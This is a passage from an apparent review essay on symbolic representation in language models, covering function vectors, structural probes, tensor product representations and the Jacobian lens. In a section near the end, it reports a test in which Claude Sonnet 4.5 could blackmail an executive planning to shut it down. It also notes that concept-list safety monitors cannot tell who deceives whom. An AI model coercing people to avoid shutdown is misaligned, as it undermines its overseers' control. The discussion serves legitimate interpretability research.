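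Wessel tested the link by adding a function vector for ABA to Gemma 2-2B, which raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy was only 13% when the retrieval heads were disabled, but still 65% when the symbolic induction heads were disabled. For ABB, disabling the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore replace most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the result into a token. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Random vectors of the same length didn't help, so the vector's direction matters as well as its size.

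### A variable, a place or a rule?

The overlap with function vectors makes the word "variable" questionable. With only two rules, "the rule is ABA" and "the next variable is A" carry the same information, so we can't tell from these experiments which one the vector represents.

The ABA and ABB tasks also don't distinguish a variable from a position, because A is always the first item and B is always the second. The symbolic induction heads might just output "copy the first item", and Yang and colleagues themselves say that the symbol abstraction heads build the variable from an item's position. Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation.

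Four-item rules could test whether symbolic induction heads represent a variable or a position. The last item repeats the second in ABCB and the third in AABB. Suppose you copy the heads' outputs from an AABB prompt into an ABCB prompt. If the outputs represent a variable for the second distinct item, the model should still answer B. If they represent "copy the third item", it should answer C. Yang and colleagues used four-item rules only to examine queries and keys, so they didn't settle this.

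A place is still abstract and can point to any token, but it is less flexible than a variable in algebra, which can appear anywhere in a formula.

### How independent of content are the vectors?

Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. It was over 98% accurate on prompts whose tokens were entirely different from those in its training prompts. The outputs therefore contain information about the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens, though they also contain some information about the tokens.

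Wessel tested whether models can use this information across different tokens. For prompts with one example, copying the symbolic induction heads' outputs raised Llama 3.1-8B to 83% on ABA, whether or not the source prompt used the same tokens. Outputs from prompts with different tokens gave 69% of the benefit of outputs from prompts with the same tokens in Gemma 2-2B, and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. So this stage seems nearly independent of content in Llama and only partly so in Gemma and Qwen.

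Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the model probably implements "an approximate version" of the three stages, but in the published version they treat this as an open question.

Li and Webb (Webb also worked on the original study) tested whether networks could apply a rule regardless of which tokens filled it. In one training condition, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The network could then identify the rule from the third token alone, since a token from the B group always meant ABB. They then tested the networks with the groups reversed. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed this test, though they had done almost perfectly on ordinary ones. Networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed, presumably because learning the rule was easier than memorising each token's group.

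A model can answer nearly every ordinary question correctly without having a rule that works for every symbol. Even when any token could fill either place, networks with small vocabularies first learned a statistical shortcut, and only after much more training did they represent the rule independently of the tokens filling it.

Li and Webb tested for this code by adding the average difference between ABB and ABA activations and checking whether the answer changed to fit the other rule. A plain feed-forward network, which has no attention heads, also passed in every run. They conclude that varied training data matters more than the transformer's design. But a network without variables could pass this test if it had a direction that stands for the rule. Their transformers also lacked the symbolic induction and retrieval heads of the second and third stages. They appeared instead to rotate the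 activation at the last position so that the output layer could read the correct token.

### Beyond three-item patterns

Yang and colleagues also tested two kinds of analogy on Llama-3.1 70B. In letter-string analogies, one letter changes to its neighbour in the alphabet, as when "i j k" becomes "i j l". In verbal analogies, the model had to supply a synonym or an opposite. They found the same three stages in both tasks. However, the heads that mattered for one verbal relation often differed from those for the other and from those for the identity rules. The model seems to reuse the general method but not all of the same heads, whereas a computer can use a single procedure for every rule of the same form.

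*In-Context Algebra* (Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that networks can learn richer rules. It trained transformers on arithmetic in groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition on a clock face. The tokens' meanings changed between sequences, so a token might stand for 3 in one sequence and 7 in the next. The models were nearly perfect, even on groups they hadn't seen in training. They learned, for instance, to answer "b times a" by copying the result of "a times b", to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, and to rule out answers by tracking which tokens belong to the same group. These rules have to work for any token because no token has a fixed meaning. But the models were trained specifically for this task, so the result doesn't show that a general language model learns the same rules from ordinary text.

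### What fragile analogies imply

Lewis and Mitchell questioned in 2024 whether language models' analogical reasoning is robust. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that results on counterfactual tasks, which change familiar assumptions, support the claim that models reason by analogy. Yang and colleagues present their three stages as further evidence of structured reasoning.

A model could have the three stages and still be fragile, because it has to notice how the items are related before it can assign variables. Identical tokens are easy to match because they start with the same embedding, but noticing that "l" comes after "k" requires knowledge of the alphabet. If a problem invents a new alphabetical order, the model has to replace that knowledge with the order given in the prompt. If it fails to do so, it might be applying the right procedure to the wrong relation. Even on the ordinary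 letter strings, Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy was 99.2% for one direction and 82.0% for the other.

Patching could show where a failed analogy went wrong. If replacing the symbol abstraction outputs with the correct ones fixed the answer, the later stages must have been working and the model had identified the wrong relation. If the answer stayed wrong, the model may have failed to apply the rule to the new case, which would be stronger evidence against the claim that it has a general way of applying rules.

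## Are whole sentences, formulas and programs stored as symbolic structures?

The tags and rules described so far involve only a few items at a time. A sentence like "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" has many more parts, which form a tree. Researchers first tried to read these trees from a model's activations. More recently, they have replaced the activations with vectors computed from an explicit symbolic formula to test whether the model still works.

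### Syntax trees as distances

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a sentence's syntax tree in the distances between its words' activations. In a dependency tree, a line links each word to the word it depends on. Both nouns in "cats chase dogs" depend on the verb, so cats and chase are one step apart, while cats and dogs are two steps apart. The probe is a matrix B, trained so that for any two words with activations h₁ and h₂,

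‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ number of steps between the words

Squared distances suit trees because they can exactly equal the number of links between words if each link has its own direction at right angles to the rest. If chase is at (0, 0), cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from each noun to the verb and 2 between the nouns. You can recover the tree by joining all the words with the shortest possible links.

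*Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the best version of the method used layer 15 of BERT-large, an early transformer, and recovered 82.5% of the links in a standard collection of parsed English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the same method could not recover the syntax trees from simpler baseline vectors. In a multilingual version of BERT, one matrix worked for every language the researchers tried.

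The probe measures only distance, so it finds the same tree shape for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" and doesn't show who chases whom. The polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), also predicts the type and direction of each link. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the original probe, training it on every layer of newer models and then comparing distances between matching words in different constructions.

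That study's matrix reduces each activation to 64 numbers, while the activations of large models contain thousands. A tree in those 64 numbers could be a small part of what the activation holds. Testing whether the whole activation has a symbolic structure requires rebuilding all of it.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER, which some of them first applied to recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018). It has three steps:

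1. Choose a set of fillers and roles to describe each input.
2. Train a linearly transformed TPR (the filler and role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b) so that its output comes as close as possible to the network's activation.
3. On new inputs, put the formula's output in place of the activation and let the rest of the network run.

If the network still gives the right output, the formula has captured the information in the activation that the output depends on. The second step only compares vectors, so the researchers can't tune the formula to make the output correct.

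Their first example was a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. One half, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector, and the other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector. The fillers are obviously the letters, but there are several plausible choices of roles. Here are five such role schemes for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles for lists of up to six letters |
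|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 |

The bag-of-words scheme, a control that records which letters are in the list but not their order, failed as expected. With bidirectional roles, the decoder produced the right list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did badly, probably because a network that reverses lists has to start from the end.

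The failures matter because they show that DISCOVER can't fit just anything. A left-to-right TPR, for example, has to obey

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

and a network is free to violate this. Having more roles doesn't guarantee a better fit either, since the neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional one despite having 35 times as many.

McCoy and colleagues then tried three tasks (copying a list of letters, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends) on four kinds of network. One was a transformer whose decoder could read only the first position, which forced the encoder to pack the whole list into one vector. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy of 97.3% for this transformer on reversing, and over 99% for the other eleven combinations of task and network. In networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter,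 the bag-of-words scheme worked fairly well.

### What a full stop stores

Large language models don't have one vector for each sentence, so the researchers studied the activation at the full stop, the first position that can carry information about the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, and trained a separate decoder for each layer to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's activation.

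The decoders never made a mistake on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They typically got more than 85% of word lists and more than half of complex sentences exactly right. Full stops therefore contain a lot of information about word order as well as content.

When the researchers gave these decoders DISCOVER's approximations of the activations, the decoders still made no errors on the simple sentences, where the approximations used the roles subject, verb and object. On lists, approximations that used bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real activations.

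For the complex sentences, the researchers compared bidirectional roles, which encode word order, with syntactic roles, which specify a word's path through the dependency tree. Bidirectional roles clearly worked better. This might have been because the decoders had to write out the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to write out syntax trees instead, but bidirectional roles still worked better. The full stop seems to hold something like a numbered list of words, and the decoder learns to parse it.

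This result fits Klein's view that transformers favour list-like formats. But it doesn't contradict the structural probe's findings, which come from comparing activations at different words. A model could store the sentence's tree across those activations and store only a list in the activation at the full stop.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

In the full-stop experiments, the decoder that read the formula's output was one the researchers had trained themselves, so the results don't show that the language model uses the structure. For a stricter test, McCoy and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-OSS-20b and let the model itself answer. They chose six tasks, shown here with simplified examples:

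| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | A function adds "Q" to the front of a list, and the program calls it on S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective recognized the doctors. | The detective recognizes the doctors. |
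| Question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

GPT-OSS normally gets 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks. The researchers replaced the activations at every token of the problem, in all 25 layers. They left the instructions and worked examples alone, since those are the same in every prompt.

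The most successful role scheme assumes that each token's activation contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines the stored word's position with the position where the model stores it. For example, "spy" has the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun" in the activation at "poet", and "subject noun, stored at the verb" in the activation at "helped". This allows an adjective to affect the noun it describes differently from how it affects other nouns.

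With these roles, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each activation contained only its own token did worse, so the model apparently stores several symbols at one position.

### Moving an adjective

If the activations are sums of fillers in roles, you can move a word by subtracting the vector for the word in its old role and adding the vector for it in its new role. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos et al., 2019) introduced this kind of edit, called constituent surgery. The edit is calculated from the formula instead of copied from the model's activations on other texts, as the patches in earlier experiments were, so its success depends on whether the formula is right.

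Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To make the economists polite instead, you change the activation at "tourists" as follows:

new = old − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

Both roles also specify that the model is storing the word at the object noun. The terms for the other words stay the same. But "economists" and "stopped" would come after "polite" in the new sentence, so their activations should also contain "polite". The researchers therefore edit every position and layer where the formula predicts a difference. If the task is to put the sentence in the present tense, the model should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists".

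In the present-tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. Replacing the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the code task, moving a letter from one list to another worked 95.0% of the time. The average success rate across all 31 kinds of edit, each tested 100 times, was 90.3%.

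Editing only the activations at the word in question worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word. So a word's identity is stored mostly at its own position, while information about its place in the structure, such as whether it is a subject or an object, is spread over many positions.

An edit that appears to change a word's grammatical role might only change its place in the word order. To check, the researchers compared two edits that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

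- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

GPT-OSS must represent more than word order, because otherwise either edit would work on either sentence. In sentences with prepositional phrases, like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. But in sentences with relative clauses, the wrong edit worked between 0% and 61% of the time, so word order probably still plays a part in some of them.

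### Combinations the formula never saw

If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can achieve a good fit by working as a lookup table, with an unrelated entry for each pair, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that the network represents cats the same way in both roles.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues omitted some pairs when they fitted the formula. For example, they fitted it without any lists that had A in first place, although the network had processed such lists. If the network's code for A in first place is unrelated to its codes for A elsewhere, the formula cannot predict it.

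They compared the results with a generous estimate of what guessing could achieve. Suppose a list contains three unseen pairs. The formula can place all the other letters, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to place them, so a guess is right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the estimate is 1/n!.

They checked the test on a network they had built with a random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted this network well on familiar pairs but failed completely on unseen ones, so the earlier results alone couldn't rule out a lookup table.

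The formula beat the baseline on nearly all the small networks, on the full stops in all seven language models (apart from the first layer in some of them), and on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. On the full stops, its success depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than it needs. In the three models where the researchers compared the two versions, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The penalty discourages lookup tables but provides no information about the missing pairs, so relying on it doesn't undermine the result.

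Arithmetic was the exception, with 43% accuracy on validation problems with two unseen pairs, below the baseline of 50%. The true chance level may be higher, since swapping two numbers that the model has to multiply doesn't change the answer. One possible reason for the low accuracy is that the formula had little to learn from, because there are only ten digits and the researchers left out three of them in each place. The edits to arithmetic problems don't show whether the formula works on unseen pairs, because they used pairs it had already seen. The evidence for reusable symbols is weakest in arithmetic, which is odd because that is where people use symbols most strictly.

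*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) provides separate evidence from a model trained on the board game Othello. Earlier probes had found directions that indicate what is on each square. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one set of vectors for squares, another for colours and a matrix to bind them, and they could derive the earlier probes from it. The directions therefore seem to be built from shared parts, at least in this small domain.

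Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that TPRs also explain why several other methods work. One is analogy by addition:

code(2 1 7) − code(3 1 0) + code(3 5 0) ≈ code(2 5 7)

In small networks trained on number sequences, adding and subtracting the vectors for three sequences to complete an analogy gave a vector whose closest match was the correct sequence 99.2% of the time. A tensor product representation (TPR) predicts this because changing the second number from 1 to 5 always adds the same vector. But a lookup table with a separate vector for each pair of number and position predicts it too, so analogies can't replace the test on unseen pairs.

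### Who chose the roles?

The researchers wrote the programs that assign the roles, and those programs do some of the analysis needed to solve each problem. In arithmetic, a number's role includes which operators have appeared so far and whether the number is negative. In code, a letter's role specifies which variable's list it belongs to. DISCOVER therefore shows that you can predict the activations from a correct analysis of the problem, but it doesn't show how GPT-OSS arrives at that analysis.

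A good fit also doesn't show that the model makes all the distinctions the formula makes. If a network recorded only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the formula could ignore the right-to-left half of each role. To find the model's own roles, you would have to remove distinctions one by one until the formula no longer fit, which McCoy and colleagues didn't attempt. Soulos and colleagues had the formula learn its own roles, but only for much smaller recurrent networks.

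In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the best-performing scheme also had the most roles (3,771 in the code task). But the number of roles doesn't fully explain performance, since a scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329 in the code task.

The range of inputs was narrow too. The problems came from templates, and every word was a single token, so the model never had to assemble a word from pieces. In the passive and present-tense tasks, no noun, verb or adjective appeared twice in a sentence. Sentences like "The doctor thanked the doctor who helped her" would be useful to add, because a symbol system has to keep two uses of the same symbol apart. GPT-OSS is the only language model the researchers studied in this depth, partly because the experiments took more than 3,000 hours of processor time.

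### Are the symbols approximate?

A decoder trained only on real activations from GPT-OSS's middle layer scored 71% on complex sentences when given real activations, and 96% when given DISCOVER's bidirectional approximations of them. McCoy and colleagues take this as direct support for limitivism, their view that networks only approximate symbol systems.

Their explanation is that the activations contain an imperfect version of a symbolic structure that the decoder learns to rely on, and that the formula supplies a clean copy of it. The decoder's greater accuracy with the formula supports this better than the success rate for edits does, because locating the symbols imprecisely could make an edit fail but wouldn't make the decoder more accurate.

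The result shows that the activations contain something besides the symbolic structure, and that it interferes with the decoder, but this remainder needn't be an error. It isn't random noise, because GPT-OSS computes essentially the same activation each time it processes the same sentence. Zhang and McCoy found that TPRs explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to summarise a text as one vector, compared with over 60% at the full stops of ordinary language models. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", so all the variation came from three words. Much of the remainder may reflect what particular words mean together, or the model's predictions about what comes next. The language model might need this information even though a decoder that only lists the words doesn't.

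An implementationalist could therefore reply that the symbols are exact and that the model stores other information on top of them. Deciding between the two accounts requires knowing whether the symbols themselves are imprecise or only hard to separate from the other information.

GPT-OSS got 24% of the syllogisms wrong, and its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced its activations with the formula's output. If imprecise symbols had caused the mistakes, these clean copies should have helped the model, as they helped the decoder. Most of the mistakes therefore probably had some other cause.

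## Which symbol-like contents can a model report and reason with?

McCoy and colleagues' formula covers every word that an activation stores, including words the model may never use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of which contents Anthropic's Claude models can put into words on request, and whether the models also reason with them.

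### The Jacobian lens

Suppose you change an activation by a tiny amount. The change spreads through the later layers, both at that token and at the tokens after it. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final layer moves for each number you changed. Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix on a thousand short texts and took the average, which gave them one matrix J for each layer. They then applied the unembedding matrix U, which turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

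scores = U · norm(J h)

Here h is the activation and norm rescales the vector. Each row of UJ is the direction for one token. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, on average across many texts.

The averaging matters because an activation also has effects specific to each text. In a question about legs, for instance, an activation representing a spider makes the model output "8". Averaging over a thousand texts on different subjects largely cancels such effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output "spider".

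There are more tokens than dimensions, so if you allow any mixture of these directions, you can build any activation at all. J-space is therefore limited to sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this kind closest to that activation, and the rest is the remainder. A sparse autoencoder splits up activations in a similar way, but researchers have to work out what each of its directions means, whereas each J-space direction comes with a word attached. The J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

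### Spanish for French

To replace one concept with another, the researchers exchange the amounts of the two directions. If an activation contains 3 × Spanish + 0.5 × French, the edit makes it 0.5 × Spanish + 3 × French and leaves the rest alone. They tried this on eight passages that never name their own language. Here is what happened with a Spanish one:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
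|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was near the top of the lens's list in all of these tasks, but only the first four answers depended on it. So the model seems to represent the language in at least two forms, one that it can name and reason with and another that keeps its sentences in Spanish. You can't tell from the list alone which of its words the model is using.

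Swaps also work on steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

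The animal swap probably doesn't change the answer directly through a bit of "8" in the "spider" direction. If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier.

The researchers also built vectors for these hidden steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. The J-space part explained only 10–15% of the variance in these vectors, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's effect also depended mostly on J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers.

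### One concept in many operations

A symbol for France should work in any operation that takes a country. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes using the same internal edit to replace "France" with "China" in four prompts. The model's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. That doesn't necessarily follow, because one direction could overlap with several copies. Still, the edit wasn't specific to capitals or currencies, and all four operations used it correctly.

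Swaps worked much better for countries than for months, animals or number words. The full experiment made 192 swaps across these four categories, with four questions for each category. The model gave the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was made at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, while month swaps succeeded some of the time, animal swaps rarely, and none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in J-space.

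Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the number words. The second explanation would fit the circular codes for numbers, since a position on several circles needn't lie along the direction for saying "seven". But numbers can enter J-space. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successive layers.

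### What the model loses without J-space

The researchers next removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to output, so that the edit would affect its reasoning and not just its output. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammaticality judgments and finding answers in a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers and trivia questions, it scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5. With the widest band of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions was close to zero. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

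Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the same tasks can also be divided by whether the model has to come up with the answer itself. It has to in the tasks where performance dropped, while in the others it mostly chooses from options or copies from a text. Trivia questions fit the automatic/flexible division poorly, because they need only a remembered fact, and Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve J-space. The language swaps are better evidence for that division, because the model had to produce text in all but one of those tasks.

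### Twenty-five words, far fewer ideas

At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are active beyond what chance would explain. A single word can activate directions for many related words, so this is not a count of separate symbols. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In a list of 80 related words, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost at once.

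So a group of word directions can together represent one idea, such as "animals". This matters if we want to treat each lens direction as a symbol, because the "whale" direction can be active when nobody has mentioned a whale and the model isn't representing any particular whale. With unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any time across all the layers in the band, and only one or two in a single layer.

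### Spiky activations

The lens scores are also unusually "spiky", meaning that most tokens score close to the average and a few score far above it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache think this is to be expected when a continuous system imitates discrete symbols. Dehaene has argued that human thought works similarly, with neurons of graded activity behaving in an all-or-none way and so supporting language and mathematics.

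It is reasonable to expect a symbolic code to look spiky, but spikiness is weak evidence that a code is symbolic. Any code that uses a few items out of many will look spiky, whether or not the items can combine into structures.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more telling experiment, which tested whether the model turns a blend of two things into one or the other. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation sat between the two countries in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was nearly always close to one country or the other, and it flipped abruptly as the proportions changed. This resembles how a computer circuit restores a voltage, and it happens between the layers, well before the model picks a token. Both J-space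 and the remainder showed the change, though it was slightly sharper in J-space. The experiment used only country names, so it's hard to say whether days of the week or numbers would behave the same way.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while exchanging drafts and ideas with the Anthropic team. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown all-or-none entry into J-space, and they discuss the mixture experiment as a later addition. They also suspected that near-synonyms inflated the figure of 25 concepts, and the word lists support this.

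They also question how closely J-space resembles the brain. They expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons, whereas J-space shares its units with the model's other computations. The brain can also sustain a thought through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single forward pass.

### Who treated whom?

None of this shows that J-space can hold a proposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out themselves that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't say how the three are related. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on three open models, using sets of four sentences like these:

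- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

The doctor gives the treatment in the first two sentences and receives it in the others. In each role, the doctor is mentioned first once and second once, so a probe can't identify the role from word order alone. The researchers trained probes to predict the role from the activation at the end of the sentence. They compared the whole activation with its J-space part, the remainder, and a random slice with as many dimensions as J-space had directions (16). Guessing would score 0.50.

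| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder without J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random slice | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The models clearly record who did what, nearly all of it outside J-space. Even probes that could multiply numbers together, which a tensor product might require, did no better on J-space than on the random slice. The comparison isn't completely even, because the J-space directions are chosen afresh for each sentence while the random ones stay fixed, and fixed directions may be easier for a linear probe to use. But the gap between 0.58 and 0.98 is far too big for that to explain.

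I put more weight on when the researchers took their measurements. They asked "Who treated someone?" after the sentence, and a transformer can't change its activations at earlier tokens. So when the model processed the sentence, nothing it had read required it to report the roles. In one of the Claude experiments, the word "past" appeared in J-space while the model read a passage if a question about tense came first, but not if the model only had to predict the next word. Roles might also appear in J-space if the question came first. The result shows that J-space doesn't hold them by default, and somebody should repeat the test with the question before the sentence.

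The 0.98 also needs some caution, because when the researchers trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence dropped below chance for every source, including the whole activation (0.283). They attribute this to the probe's set-up. At the person's own token, accuracy on new pairs was 0.594 to 0.644 for the whole activation and 0.510 to 0.524 for J-space. A role that works like a place in a symbolic structure should carry over from doctors to drivers, but here it barely does, even outside J-space.

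### One ablation worked

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by editing. They found directions that made a model more likely to name a given person, but pushing along them had no more effect on who filled which role than pushing along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. However, their check on the editing method failed. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" should have raised the probability of "nurse" by at least 0.05, but raised it by at most 0.005 in any of the three models. They edited only one layer, whereas the Claude swaps covered a whole band of layers, so their edits may have been too weak. The failed steering is therefore very weak evidence about J-space.

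Removing J-space gave one positive result. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, deleting the ten strongest directions at the person's token cut accuracy on role questions from 99% to 74%. The model still identified which person matched a professional description 92% of the time, so the deletion hadn't simply erased the information about who was present. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, and the drop in accuracy appeared with three versions of the lens.

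Qwen showed no such damage. Dawlah and colleagues also count Gemma-3-12B as negative, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 74% at the same token, and the comparison with the other task didn't meet their own conditions. I'd call the Gemma result undecided. It's also odd that J-space matters for roles in a model where a probe can hardly find roles in J-space. The model may need the person's concept in J-space to look up a role stored somewhere else.

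### From lists of words to propositions

A list of a model's active concepts might include "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" whether the model is planning to deceive the user or the user is planning to deceive the model. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a safety monitor that reads only such lists would treat the two cases alike. Real readouts have the same problem. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens listed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before the model replied. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion. They may be right, but the list would look much the same if the model were thinking of its own shutdown as a murder, or noticing that someone had set up a blackmail story.

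One remedy is to take the concepts from the lens and look for the connections in the rest of the activation, as propositional probes already do. Another is the oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues trained on Haiku 4.5 to describe an activation in short phrases. On the blackmail emails it produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him", which at least identify the target. But a language model writes these phrases, and it could be supplying the grammar itself. Its training rewards phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the original activation, which limits how much it can invent, but the phrases account for only about 31% of the variance. Nobody has reported running the oracle lens on pairs such as "the doctor treated the lawyer" and "the lawyer treated the doctor", which use the same words in different roles.

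## What is lost when symbols share one vector?

A computer stores each symbol in its own place in memory, so storing another doesn't disturb the ones already there. When a network stores several symbols by adding their vectors, the symbols share the same numbers, and each one makes the others harder to read. The difficulty depends on the number of symbols, the number of dimensions in the vector and how the network reads it.

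### Reading one item back from a sum

Take N random vectors of length 1, each with d numbers, and add them up. To check whether the sum contains a particular vector v, take its dot product with v. If v is in the sum, the result is

v · v + (v · w₁ + v · w₂ + …) = 1 + noise

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the other N − 1 vectors. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The dot products therefore partly cancel, and the noise grows with the square root of their number:

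noise ≈ √((N − 1)/d)

With d = 4,096, a typical dot product is 1/64. If the sum contains 100 vectors, the noise is √99/64, or about 0.16. A stored vector then scores 1 and an absent one scores 0, each give or take 0.16.

Any one absent vector is very unlikely to score close to 1, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000 chances of a false match. A standard estimate puts the largest of that many random scores at about 0.72, which is √(2 ln 50,000), or 4.65, times the noise.

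| Items in the sum | Noise | Largest false match | Stored items that outscore every absent word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 98% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 61% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 16% |

The values in the last column come from a formula in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018). With 100 items, the readout fails for about two. With 400, some absent word usually scores above 1, and the readout fails for most of the stored items.

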